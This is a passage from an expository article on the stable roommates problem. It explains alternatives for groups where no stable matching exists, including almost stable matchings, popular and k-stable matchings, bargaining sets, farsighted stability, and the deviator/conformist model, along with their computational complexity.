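The rule also doesn't protect the pairs it forms. In the ten-person example, leaving out person 1 and using the pairs 4–7, 5–8 and 6–9 gives a maximum stable matching, but 7 would soon leave for 1. *A new solution for the roommate problem* (Biró, Inarra and Molis, 2014) therefore combines Tan's rule with a requirement that as many pairs as possible be irreversible, meaning that later blocking can't break them up. This rules out pairing persons 4 to 9 as 4–7, 5–8 and 6–9, and keeps the other two arrangements of those six.

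When no matching is stable, a group can choose an *almost stable* matching, which has the fewest possible blocking pairs. Each of the three ways to house all four roommates has one blocking pair. Tan's choice, which pairs only 1 and 2, has two, 2–3 and 3–4. Biró and colleagues found that Tan's aim and the aim of minimizing blocking pairs conflict in general.

Finding an almost stable matching, one with as few blocking pairs as possible, is NP-hard even when everybody accepts everybody, and also when nobody lists more than three people. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number of blocking pairs within a factor of roughly √*n* of the minimum. *Stable Matching with Deviators and Conformists* (Glitzner, Kwanashie and Manlove, 2026) reviews these results.

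Finding a matching with the fewest possible blocking pairs is manageable when that number is tiny. We can guess which pairs will block, delete them from the preference lists and use Irving's algorithm to check whether the remaining lists have a stable matching. A group of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs, so finding a matching with one blocking pair takes at most 4,950 runs. Two blocking pairs may take about 12 million runs, and three about 20 billion.

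The main objection is that the number of blocking pairs is a poor measure of how much trouble they cause. The single blocking pair among the four roommates is enough to start the endless cycle. In an almost stable matching, one person may also belong to most of the blocking pairs. Glitzner and Manlove have studied minimizing the largest number of blocking pairs that any one person belongs to instead, but deciding whether this number can be one or less is also NP-complete.

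**Popular matchings.** The group could also vote. A matching is *popular* if, for every alternative, at least as many people prefer that matching as prefer the alternative. Moving from 1–2, 3–4 to 1–4, 2–3 pleases 2, 3 and 4 and displeases only 1, so the first matching is not popular. Moving from 1–4, 2–3 to 1–3, 2–4 pleases 1 and 3 but displeases 2 and 4, so the vote is a tie and 1–4, 2–3 is popular. Each move around this cycle pleases two ring members and displeases one, so it wins the vote unless person 4 opposes it. His preferences can't be circular, so he can't favor all three moves, and at least one of the three matchings is always popular.

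Without person 4, the ring has no popular matching, because for every matching, two of its three members prefer a different one. When the number of people is odd and everyone accepts everyone, only stable matchings are popular, so Irving's algorithm can determine whether a popular matching exists. Glitzner and Manlove report that this decision problem is NP-complete in general.

Popularity protects a matching only against changes that need a vote. The matching 1–4, 2–3 ties with the alternative in a vote, but 1 and 3 can move in together without one. The rule therefore suits a group that can enforce its decisions, such as a class choosing partners for the whole term.

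*Computational complexity of k-stable matchings* (Aziz, Csáji and Cseh, 2025) studies a related test that counts only the people who gain. A matching is *k-stable* if no other matching is better for at least *k* people. Both popular matchings of the four roommates are 3-stable. None of their matchings is 2-stable, because each has a blocking pair, and both people in that pair would gain by being matched together. Checking whether a given matching is *k*-stable is fast, but how hard it is to determine whether one exists depends on the size of *k* relative to the group.

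With the *bargaining set*, as in the shoe market, an objection by two people doesn't count if a third person can answer it with a counteroffer. For roommates, one of the two must prefer the counteroffer to their new arrangement, and it must leave the third person no worse off than he was in the original matching. We also require that no other matching be better for everybody.

When 1 and 4 are together and 2 and 3 are alone, 2 and 3 would like to pair up. But 1 can answer by offering himself to 3, since 3 prefers him to 2 and he prefers 3 to 4. In the same way, 2 can answer an objection by 1 and 3, and 3 can answer one by 1 and 2. Since 4 has his favourite, no other matching is better for everybody, so this one passes. No other matching does. For example, if 2 and 3 also paired up, 1 and 3 could object, and 2 would have no answer, because a counteroffer to 1 would mean giving up 3, his favourite.

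The rule leaves 2 and 3 in separate rooms even though they could share one without harming anyone. But if 2 may compare his counteroffer with being left alone, instead of with what he had originally, he can answer the objection. All three matchings that give everyone a roommate then pass, because anyone who leaves risks ending up alone.

Looking further ahead doesn't produce a definite answer either. In *Farsighted Stability for Roommate Markets*, Klaus, Klijn and Walzl (2009) suppose that people judge a move by the matching it finally leads to. They define a *farsightedly stable set* as a set of matchings such that farsighted people would never move from one matching in the set to another, but could reach the set from any matching outside it. A single matching forms such a set only if it is stable in the ordinary sense. Some unsolvable markets have a larger set, while others, including the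 four roommates, have none. Person 3 would leave 2 for 1 even after considering that 2 and 4 would then move in together, and the same holds for every other step of the cycle.

### When only some people will make the first move

All these rules assume that anyone might leave an assigned partner for a better one. In practice, many people stay where the housing office puts them unless someone invites them to leave. Glitzner and colleagues call these people *conformists* and those who look for something better *deviators*. A well-staffed hospital, for instance, can telephone applicants after a match to see who would rather work there, while a small one can't. Two conformists who would prefer each other stay put, but a deviator can form a blocking pair with anyone, including a conformist. The question is whether there is a matching in which no deviator belongs to a blocking pair.

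In the four-person market, whether a matching can last depends on how many members of the ring are deviators. If person 1 is the only deviator, we can pair him with his favourite, 2, and put 3 with 4. The only blocking pair is then 2 and 3, who are both conformists, so they stay with their partners. Person 4 can be a deviator as well, since nobody wants to leave a partner for him. But if two members of the ring are deviators, every matching fails, because any blocking pair within the ring contains at least one of them.

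Suppose only some people, called deviators, would initiate a switch to a new partner. We can then ask whether some matching leaves no deviator in a blocking pair. Irving's algorithm answers this when everyone is a deviator, and any matching works when nobody is. Glitzner and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete when only some people are deviators and people can refuse some partners. Even in a marriage market, where a stable matching always exists, the problem is NP-complete if the matching must also contain as many pairs as possible.

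Fast methods exist when preference lists are very short, or when they are fairly short and there are few deviators. If five deviators each list four people, each has five options, counting being alone, so we can try every combination in at most 5⁵ = 3,125 cases. In each case, anyone a deviator prefers to their own assignment must get a partner whom that person prefers to the deviator. Conformists can't block with each other, so the rest is an ordinary matching problem, which computers solve quickly.

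The office also has to know who the deviators are. It might estimate this from past behaviour, but if students learn how it chooses, they have a reason to behave like deviators. In the four-person market, person 1 gets his favourite because he is the one who would complain, and person 3 gets the roommate nobody wants because he wouldn't.
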